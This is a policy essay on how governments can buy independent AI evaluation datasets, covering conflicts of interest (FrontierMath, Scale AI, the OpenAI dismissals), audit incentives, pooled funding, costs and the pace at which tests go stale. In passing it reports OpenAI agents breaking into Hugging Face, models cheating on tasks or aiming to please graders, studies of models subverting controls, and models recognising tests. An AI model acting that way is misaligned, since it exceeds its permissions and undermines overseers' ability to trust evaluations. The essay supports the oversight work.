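### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it gets only the questions.

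Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore study most of the test while its competitors can't.

The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record score, that December. The contract didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post by one of the contractors, most of them seem to have believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

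Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a separate set remained private. But the forum user bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform* that this private set didn't exist yet, and Epoch AI's later clarification described it as still being finalised.

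There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it could have benefited from them in other ways. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used them for validation, which means checking how well a model is doing during development. Choosing between versions that way would inflate the final score, as it could on Arena. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own run, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December. The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, since the two runs used different versions of the model and different amounts of computing, but it is a good reason for somebody other than the owner to run the test.

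Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both. These changes improve disclosure but leave the ownership unchanged. OpenAI has also commissioned a further set of harder problems.

A government that had paid for the 300 problems could have owned them and kept the solutions from every developer. It should also refuse any clause that lets a funder stay anonymous. Without such a clause, the mathematicians could have decided whether to work for the funder before writing anything.

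### Scale AI

In February 2025, the US institute now called CAISI chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator. The two would develop new tests together, and developers of any size could have Scale run them. Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the government. Scale argued that otherwise governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive.

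Four months later, Meta, one of the companies whose models Scale was supposed to test, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which limits its formal control, and there is no sign that it influenced a test. It isn't clear how much testing Scale did under the agreement. But Meta's rivals would have had good reason not to give Scale their unreleased models.

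Even before Meta bought a stake in it, Scale had a conflict of interest, because it made its money by selling data to AI developers. Other firms with the experts and software to produce a large dataset quickly have the same conflict. Developers could also keep their results private, so a company with a bad score did not have to disclose it, whether or not Meta owned part of Scale.

A public buyer can't stop a supplier from selling itself. But the contract for the 500 tasks could require the supplier to report any planned sale of a large stake, and let the public buyer cancel the contract and take back every copy of the tasks before the sale goes through. This only works if the government owns the tasks, because otherwise a developer that buys the supplier also gets the tasks.

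Employees are harder to deal with, because a person who spent a year designing deception tasks can take a job at an AI company and bring everything they remember. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also worry that evaluators who hope for such a job will go easy on their future employer. People who leave AI companies to become evaluators can also have a conflict of interest, because they often hold shares that they can't sell for some time.

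### Who decides what to test

There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing the specification of a public dataset. Such influence would be hard to spot, because agencies normally ask companies for advice before they buy, and a developer that says half-truths are too subjective to test may be right. There is still reason to expect developers to apply pressure, because the more a company's business depends on a score, the more it gains by influencing the test. Esposito and Zhang formalise this argument.

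The nearest case is a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model causing at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agency working under such a law would have little reason to pay for 500 tasks about an AI agent misleading its office manager, even though small deceptions may be an early sign of larger ones.

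Anthropic is entitled to propose a law, and a high threshold is defensible, since a government shouldn't block a product over a trivial fault. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the question, because some of them work for organisations that evaluate everyday uses of AI and would get more work if the law covered everyday harms.

Companies may also shape a specification without lobbying anyone. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, which found that many evaluators share social and professional circles with AI company staff and think about risk in similar ways. If everyone who drafts the deception tasks used to work in the same three laboratories, the tasks will probably cover what people there already worry about. A buyer could ask fraud investigators or care-home managers to suggest situations to test, and publish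 any comments developers make on the draft.

### Access and the dismissals at OpenAI

Even a perfectly independent test of a closed model usually requires asking the developer for access. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time to finish.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at the company, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. METR published its report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

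OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it hasn't said what they were. It didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

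*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

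Outsiders can't tell who is right. In Korbak's case, both sides could be sincere. OpenAI may believe that he gave METR more than the company's rules allowed, and he may believe that the investigation required it. Companies do have real secrets, and an employee who helps an evaluator isn't free to share everything. Either way, the remaining staff have seen a colleague lose his job, by his account for how he talked to METR, and the next person who answers an evaluator's questions may decide that it's safer to say less.

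The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI hasn't ended its work with METR. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are taking part in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot announced on 16 November in which outsiders work inside the company.

The access they get is narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused the narrower terms.

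The terms differ between the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI has little to lose from granting that right if the access is good, so a government should insist on it in every such arrangement.

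A public body that buys a deception test should settle the terms of access to the model before it pays for the tasks. The agreement could specify the model version, the number of days and the records that testers will see. It could also name a contact at the company and list the questions that person may answer without asking a lawyer first. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid published finding. If a developer withheld its model, the public body would then report that testers couldn't assess it, which is better for the public than publishing nothing.

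### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an evaluator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company might hire a firm to test its model.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

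The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose its own auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched those rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, which are tiny particles in smoke. The rechecks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false reports gave a reading just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

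The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This matters more than the honest reports do, since the point of an audit is to reduce pollution.

This is a strong result, because the random selection of plants rules out most other explanations. But the changes came as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the central pool and how much from the rechecks. A simple inequality suggests why they work well together. If G is what an evaluator gains by being lenient, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the evaluator then loses, honesty pays when:

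q × L > G

Suppose a lenient report brings an evaluator £50,000 of repeat business, and getting caught would cost it £200,000 in lost contracts. The buyer must catch more than 25% of lenient reports to make leniency unprofitable. If random assignment and central payment cut the gain to £10,000, the threshold falls to 5%. A buyer that changes who pays but never rechecks reports catches no lenient ones, so it relies on evaluators having nothing left to gain from leniency.

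Some parts of the Gujarat scheme carry over to AI less well. A second engineer can repeat a measurement with a probe in the same chimney, but two experts may disagree about whether an agent deceived its manager. Rechecking a deception test would require rerunning the tasks on the same model and having new people judge the records. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, while AI has a handful of leading developers and, as the public contracts show, few qualified suppliers. Random assignment among three firms is still possible, but each firm will soon know all the developers well.

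The plants probably cut their emissions because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An AI testing institute that can only publish a report shouldn't expect the same response.

Unlike a plant auditor, who reports on one client, a firm that writes 500 deception tasks produces a test for every developer. It could favour one developer by leaving out a situation that developer's model handles badly, and rechecking the scores wouldn't reveal the omission. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks is to have a second supplier write 50 tasks from the same definition of deception and see whether they give similar results.

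### A pooled fund

The Gujarat design doesn't require taxpayers to pay. Companies can pay into a common fund, provided that somebody else decides who gets the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose such a fund for AI, to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, capital spending was $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. A single contribution at the low end would pay for the £4.5 million dataset and leave some money for upkeep.

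An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, start the fund, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. At the time, Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which does this type of work and could apply to the fund.

If a developer rents its computing from a cloud company, the cloud company would pay most of the 0.05% levy, because the developer has little capital spending of its own. A charge on total spending on computing would be fairer. The bigger flaw is that the scheme is voluntary. A company that dislikes the first year's results could stop paying in the second, and the people running the fund would know that when they chose the evaluators.

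Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay in advance. They point to the compulsory fees charged by the American body that oversees public companies' auditors, and to the fees drug companies pay toward the government's review of new medicines. Their counterexample is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed. Meta can't withdraw the $130 million it put into the board's trust, even if it dislikes a decision, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust from time to time.

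Under the plan, a committee would assign evaluators to companies. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't choose its own. The fund would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones. It wouldn't pay more for favourable results or for finding more failures, because paying more for failures would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate them.

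All this would need several new bodies, which could take years to build. Illinois has made a start with a law requiring large developers to have annual audits from 2028 by outside firms that are financially independent of them. A public buyer can get much of the benefit sooner by spending its own budget under the same rules.

Paying for tests from a pooled fund seems fairer than using taxes, because the developers who contribute to it create the risk and make the profit. The fund also grows with the industry. But if five developers contribute, all five will watch how the fund spends their money, and they will probably agree with one another that some tests are unreasonable.

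### Rotation, disclosure and recusal

Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators who work with a single AI company move on after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation stops evaluators from getting too friendly with a client, but it also loses what they have learned about the client's models and requires replacements, who are scarce. For a dataset, a reasonable compromise is to keep the same firm writing the tasks and regularly change the outside experts who check them.

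Disclosure is cheaper. If Epoch AI had named OpenAI from the start, its contributors could have made an informed choice, and readers could have decided whether to discount o3's score. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and people can see so many disclosures that they stop paying attention. It works best when it triggers a specific restriction. For example, a firm that gets more than a fifth of its income from AI developers might be allowed to write tasks but not to do the final check on them.

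Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from guidance by Stosz and others (2025) that nobody may evaluate a company if they or a close relative directly own shares in it. The rule is easy to check and hard to dispute. But it could exclude some of the best people for years, until they can sell the shares they earned at an AI company. A buyer could let them work on general task design but not on any test of their old employer's models.

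Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate. American law has restricted auditors in this way since 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor millions in consulting fees, and the auditor missed or ignored the company's fraud. For datasets, the closest equivalent is a firm that sells a government a deception test and also sells developers training data on honesty. Banning this would rule out much of the market, but the government could at least require the firm to use separate staff for the two jobs.

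The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and recusal. The subjects are sensible, but evaluators can insist on the conditions only if they can afford to turn down work, and a small non-profit may not be able to. A public buyer is in a stronger position because it could write the conditions into every contract and refuse to use results from evaluators who worked without them.

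### Why developers should be involved at all

Keeping AI companies away from public tests altogether would probably make the tests worse, though it would be the simplest approach. Developers have more experience than anyone else of how models cheat and fail, and some evidence exists only on their computers. For example, the experiment on whether OpenAI's o3 aimed to please its grader needed versions of the model that only OpenAI had. Cooperation doesn't always produce findings that favor the company. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on that study, and the result wasn't flattering to OpenAI.

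Developers also complain, fairly, that outsiders get things wrong. An evaluator may use a model with the wrong settings or mistake a software fault for deception, and the developer is often the first to notice. Epoch AI argues that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more impact. That's probably true, since companies pay attention to tests they helped to create, but they also gain the most from tests that suit them.

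The developers' security concerns are legitimate too. An evaluator with deep access to a model could leak it or lose it to hackers. To reduce this risk, Kalkar and colleagues propose background checks, confidentiality agreements and controlled computers. They would also let a company propose an alternative when it objects to a request. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

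These arguments justify consulting developers, but not giving them a say in the decisions. For the 500 deception tasks, a developer could comment in writing on the definition of deception, supply a model, and respond to the results before publication. It shouldn't read the live tasks, choose the supplier, or be able to delay the report indefinitely. The public body could give the developer, say, 30 days to respond and then publish the response next to the findings.

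### What public money leaves open

If a government pays for a dataset, the supplier no longer depends on the tested company for that job. The other four routes to capture stay open unless the government closes them separately.

| Route | Does public payment close it? | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the evaluator | Yes, for that contract | A limit on the supplier's other income from developers |
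| Owning or seeing the test | No, though the buyer can now demand ownership | A written ban on developers' use of the tasks, and secure testing |
| Buying or employing the supplier | No | Notice of any sale, the right to cancel, and recusal |
| Shaping the specification | No | Published comments, and topics from people outside the industry |
| Controlling access | No | A legal right to test, or a detailed agreement, and reports on what testers couldn't see |

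The American government chose Scale AI as an evaluator, but this did not stop Meta from buying nearly half of the company. METR would have needed OpenAI's staff and records to investigate the Hugging Face break-in no matter who had commissioned the investigation.

Even the first route may stay partly open. A supplier with one government contract and ten from AI companies still has reason to avoid displeasing those companies. Public programmes can also include private money. About a fifth of the budget for AISI's Alignment Project came from OpenAI. The risk there is modest because the money supports research grants and doesn't buy tests of OpenAI's models, but funding the deception test in the same way would be a serious mistake.

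Public funding also gives politicians influence over the tests. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It is hard to build a test around a specification that changes with each election, and checking only foreign models for political bias will miss any in domestic ones. Elected governments are still allowed to set priorities, and Chinese censorship is a reasonable thing to measure.

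There is no well-documented case of a government altering the result of an AI test to please a minister or protect a national champion. But a government can interfere less visibly by not commissioning an awkward test, cutting the budget or delaying approval of the report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. They also concede that political conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones, and that nobody yet knows how to measure them.

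Some protections don't require new research. The agency could have a five-year budget and a director with a fixed term. It could publicly list each test on the day it signs the contract, so that outsiders would know if one was cancelled. Suppliers could have the right to publish their results if the agency hasn't done so within 90 days, except for material that would help someone build a weapon. Several governments could also buy the deception test together, since it's harder for a minister to suppress a report that two other countries have.

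## Whether public purchasing is fast and affordable enough

Independent checkers, secure testing and outside reviewers make a dataset more expensive and take time to arrange. Published prices for AI test items range from about £2 to £15,000 each, mostly because the prices cover very different things. The table converts them to pounds at assumed rates of $1.30 and €1.15 to the pound.

| Purchase | Basis | Cost per item | What the figure leaves out |
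|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest | $171,800 for 62,000 | £2 | The platform, judging and failed attempts |
| Humanity's Last Exam questions | $500,000 for 2,500 | £150 | Review, staff and later corrections |
| CVE-Bench tasks | 5 to 24 hours each, at $50 an hour | £190 to £920 | Design of the benchmark, management |
| TheAgentCompany tasks | Nearly $1 million for 175 | £4,400 | Computing infrastructure |
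| AISI bounty tasks | £100 to £200 per hour of development | £3,000 to £15,000 | Staff review, computing awards, failed designs |
| EU tender | About €0.5 million per lot per year | No item count | Nothing obvious, but it buys much more than data |

The two lowest prices in the table depend on unpaid work. The £150 for an exam question covers only prize money, and most accepted questions earned none. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to expect to spend three to five minutes on each question, which helps explain how so many wrong answers got through. Paying reviewers £100 an hour for three four-minute reviews of each of the 13,000 questions they received would add about £100 to the cost of each of the final 2,500 public questions. Checking each of those 2,500 for two hours at the same rate would add another £200. A public buyer would therefore pay about £450 per question, still without paying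 most of the writers.

At UK AISI's rates, 200 agent tasks would cost £0.6 million to £3 million, or £1.8 million at the midpoint of £9,000 each. These figures exclude the £2,000 computing awards and the cost of checking the tasks. Suppose 300 people build one task each, 200 tasks pass, and staff spend ten hours checking each of the 300 at £100 an hour. Computing awards and checking would then add £900,000, raising the cost per accepted task from £9,000 to £13,500.

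TheAgentCompany's 3,000 hours come to about 17 hours per task, or about $860 per task at METR's minimum rate. For a buyer planning something similar, the hours are probably a better guide than Krier and Wang's high dollar estimate.

If an EU contractor spent a full year's funding of €0.5 million on tasks at £9,000 each, the Commission would get fewer than 50 tasks. The contractor would have nothing left for the workshops, briefings and red-teaming it must also provide. METR, which does comparable work, sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of research in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

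None of these prices includes running the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running every task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. Several people then review any run that looks like cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, even when nobody has to write a new task.

### The price of a human baseline

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If a buyer wants two usable attempts per task and has to pay for three at $50 an hour, this human baseline costs $1,200 for an eight-hour task and $6,000 for a 40-hour task. For tasks longer than about 78 hours, the baseline costs more than the £9,000 the buyer paid for the task itself.

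METR has mostly relied on estimates of how long its longest tasks take people. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Most human times in its November update are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the speed at which horizons double by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves would be off by a factor of 2.3.

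A buyer that wants to follow the trend can therefore save money by using estimates, but they are too imprecise for a government that writes a number into a rule. If the rule applies to models that can do 40-hour tasks, an error of that size means the real threshold could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Deception tasks need a different kind of baseline because the buyer wants to know how often people mislead their manager in the same situation, not how long the work takes. That requires many people for a short time each. Twenty people spending two hours each on one task would cost $2,000, so a buyer might collect these baselines for only 50 of its 500 tasks, at a total cost of $100,000.

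### Nine months of waiting

The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update. If a purchase takes t months, task length grows over that time by a factor of:

2^(t/3.6)

The table applies this rate to past government purchases. Progress was slower during some of them, so the last column shows how much progress would happen during the same wait today.

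| Purchase | Time taken | What the buyer had at the end | Growth in task length at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU tender, first notice to announced winners | 9 months | Contractors | 5.7 times |
| Alignment Project, launch to announced grants | 7 months | Grantees | 3.8 times |
| AISI chemistry and biology tests, invitation to contract | 6 months | A contractor | 3.2 times |
| NIST chemistry and biology tests, notice to first order | 6 months | Five approved suppliers and one order | 3.2 times |
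| AISI bounty, first briefing to final deadline | Just over 4 months | Finished tasks | 2.3 times |

Only the bounty's time includes delivery of the data. The other four times end when the supplier could start work, so the bounty looks even better than it does in a direct comparison. If an EU contractor needs six months to build its first tests, the total is 15 months, and task length grows 18-fold in that time.

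A slow purchase also makes a test more expensive if the test has to stay ahead of the models. Suppose a buyer writes its specification when the best models can finish tasks that take people a 40-hour working week, roughly the level that Faisal reports for November 2026. Nine months later, the models would be able to finish tasks that take people about 225 hours, and after 15 months, about 720 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work. For 500 tasks of that last length, the human baselines alone would cost $18 million at METR's minimum rate, with one attempt per task.

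The 3.6-month doubling time may not last, and estimates have varied a lot. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Over nine months, the first rate gives about 2.6-fold growth and the second more than eightfold. A sixfold rise is a reasonable but uncertain planning assumption for software tasks.

A sixfold rise in task length also doesn't always mean the same rise in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length.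 The leading models passed that range long ago, so this affects comparisons with old models more than it affects a buyer's plans for next year.

Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

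The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the extrapolation relies on a separate index of test scores and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the direction is believable, because METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. A public buyer could therefore expect a realistic office task, with contradictory emails and no clear instructions, to stay difficult for longer than a neat coding exercise, but also to be harder to score.

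### How quickly a new test runs out

METR's experience shows that keeping tests hard enough for new models is difficult even for specialists who don't need to hold a tender. In January 2026 it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but warned at the time that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. By 8 May, just over three months later, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

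When a test runs short of hard tasks, its results become imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A government couldn't tell from that result whether the model could do less than a day's work or more than a week's.

The November update added longer tasks, and some that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There are still only a few, so METR can't say much about how fast models are improving at them.

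One of the judgement tasks is directly relevant to the price of tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models may soon be able to design decent tests, but a buyer can't yet cut its budget on that assumption.

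### Ways to buy faster

Much of the delay in a tender comes from checking suppliers and agreeing terms, before anyone discusses a particular test. A buyer can do this once and then place many orders, known as call-off contracts, under the same agreement. NIST took almost four months to sign its basic ordering agreements with five suppliers, and two more months to place the first order. If later orders also take two months, task length grows by a factor of 1.5 during the wait instead of 5.7.

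The EU's contracts could work in a similar way. They last about three years and let the Commission request some studies, so it may have to wait the nine months only once. This depends on how quickly the Commission can approve a request and whether the contractor still has money and staff in the third year.

A standing list can also shut out new suppliers. If NIST never adds to its five suppliers, a new group with a better idea for a deception test can't get an order for up to five years. A dynamic purchasing system like AISI's avoids this because suppliers can join at any time. The buyer might also pay each supplier a small retainer to keep a few experts available between orders.

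FAS suggests using Tradewinds, a platform the US Defense Department already has for buying technology quickly. Its proposal is mostly about testing the AI products the department buys, but the same idea would work for buying tests. An agency that already has a fast purchasing route should try it before designing a new one.

A bounty can run continuously, with no annual deadline. AISI's bounty had a fixed closing date, although AISI was willing to review early applications before then. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, reviewed short proposals as they arrived and aimed to answer within two weeks. A public body could do the same and buy about 40 deception tasks a month. If a task takes three months from design to acceptance, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that time.

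A continuous bounty needs permanent reviewers, though, and reviewers are already scarce. The body also has to update its criteria without cheating people who have started work. The fair rule is to judge each task by the criteria in force when its design was approved, but the body will then sometimes pay for a task it no longer wants much.

Suppliers can write some tasks at several levels of difficulty. In a deception task, for example, the agent could send one report about a failed test, while in a harder version it would have to answer questions from three colleagues who each know part of the truth. If the first version of a task costs £9,000 and each harder one £2,000, 500 tasks with three versions each would cost £6.5 million, compared with £13.5 million for 1,500 separate tasks. The buyer could hold back the hardest versions until it needed them.

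Joining short tasks together doesn't make a hard one unless the later steps depend on the earlier ones. METR points out that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could divide them up. Three versions of a task also share the same weaknesses, so if models recognise the simulated office in one, they will probably recognise it in all three.

### Paying for upkeep

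METR's January revision shows roughly what upkeep involves. In the ten months after it published its first 170 tasks, METR removed 15, amended 53 and added 73. Most removals and amendments dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

A buyer that revised 500 deception tasks at the same rate as METR would remove 44, amend 156 and add 215. If a new task costs £9,000 and an amendment £1,000, the additions and amendments would cost about £2.1 million in less than a year, nearly half of the original £4.5 million. METR's real cost was presumably lower, since its additions came from an existing collection. An honesty test also doesn't need to grow in the same way. Replacing only the 44 removed tasks and amending the 156 would cost about £550,000, or 12% of the original price.

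So a buyer with £4.5 million would do better to order 350 tasks for £3.15 million and keep £1.35 million for repairs and replacements. Budgets that expire at the end of the financial year make this difficult. A public body can partly get around that by including upkeep in the original contract, with a right to cancel.

### Data that ages more slowly

The doubling time measures how quickly models get better at tasks, mostly in software. It gives little indication of how quickly other kinds of data lose their value, and a nine-month tender may be harmless for many of them.

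People's preferences are the clearest example of data that stays useful as models improve. If 2,000 British adults say which answers they would rather receive about caring for elderly parents, the release of a stronger model doesn't make their preferences wrong. The model answers they compared do become dated, as those in the PRISM dataset have, but the questions, participant profiles and method remain usable.

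The French government has built compar:IA, a service that collects people's preferences between AI answers on a large scale, mostly in French. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) gives the answer "comme ci, comme ça" to the question of whether these preferences differ from the mainly English ones on Arena. That is weak evidence that preferences partly carry over between languages, and no evidence about whether they last. A permanent service does solve the problem of dated answers, because it can add new models to the comparisons without a new tender.

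A buyer could measure directly how quickly the data ages. The example specification for British preference data has raters repeat 5% of their comparisons after a week. The buyer could ask the same people to repeat them again after a year. If they matched their first choices 80% of the time after a week and 78% after a year, their preferences would have hardly changed. If they matched only 60% after a year, the buyer would know it needed to collect the data more often. This would cost very little if the raters had already agreed to be invited back.

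It is less certain how long tests of honesty stay useful. A model doesn't automatically become more honest as it gets better at coding, so these tests won't necessarily saturate as quickly as METR's. But newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so an honesty test could stop working even while its scores stay the same. There seems to be no published estimate of how long that takes, and the buyer can find out only by checking whether each new generation of models recognises the tasks.

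Red-team corpora probably go out of date fastest, at least for their original purpose. Once developers have trained against a set of attacks, as the Gray Swan contest's sponsors can, an attack that worked in April may fail on the next model. An old corpus is still useful for checking that a developer hasn't reintroduced a weakness it had fixed.

A public body can match the purchasing method to these differences. It can hold an ordinary tender for a panel of raters, a pool of people for human baselines, or a firm to check other suppliers' work, since it will need these for years. It should buy difficult agent tasks and new attacks through call-off orders or a continuous bounty. For honesty tests, it could agree on a written definition of deception during the slow months of a tender, then order the tasks in small batches. The definition should outlast any one set of tasks.
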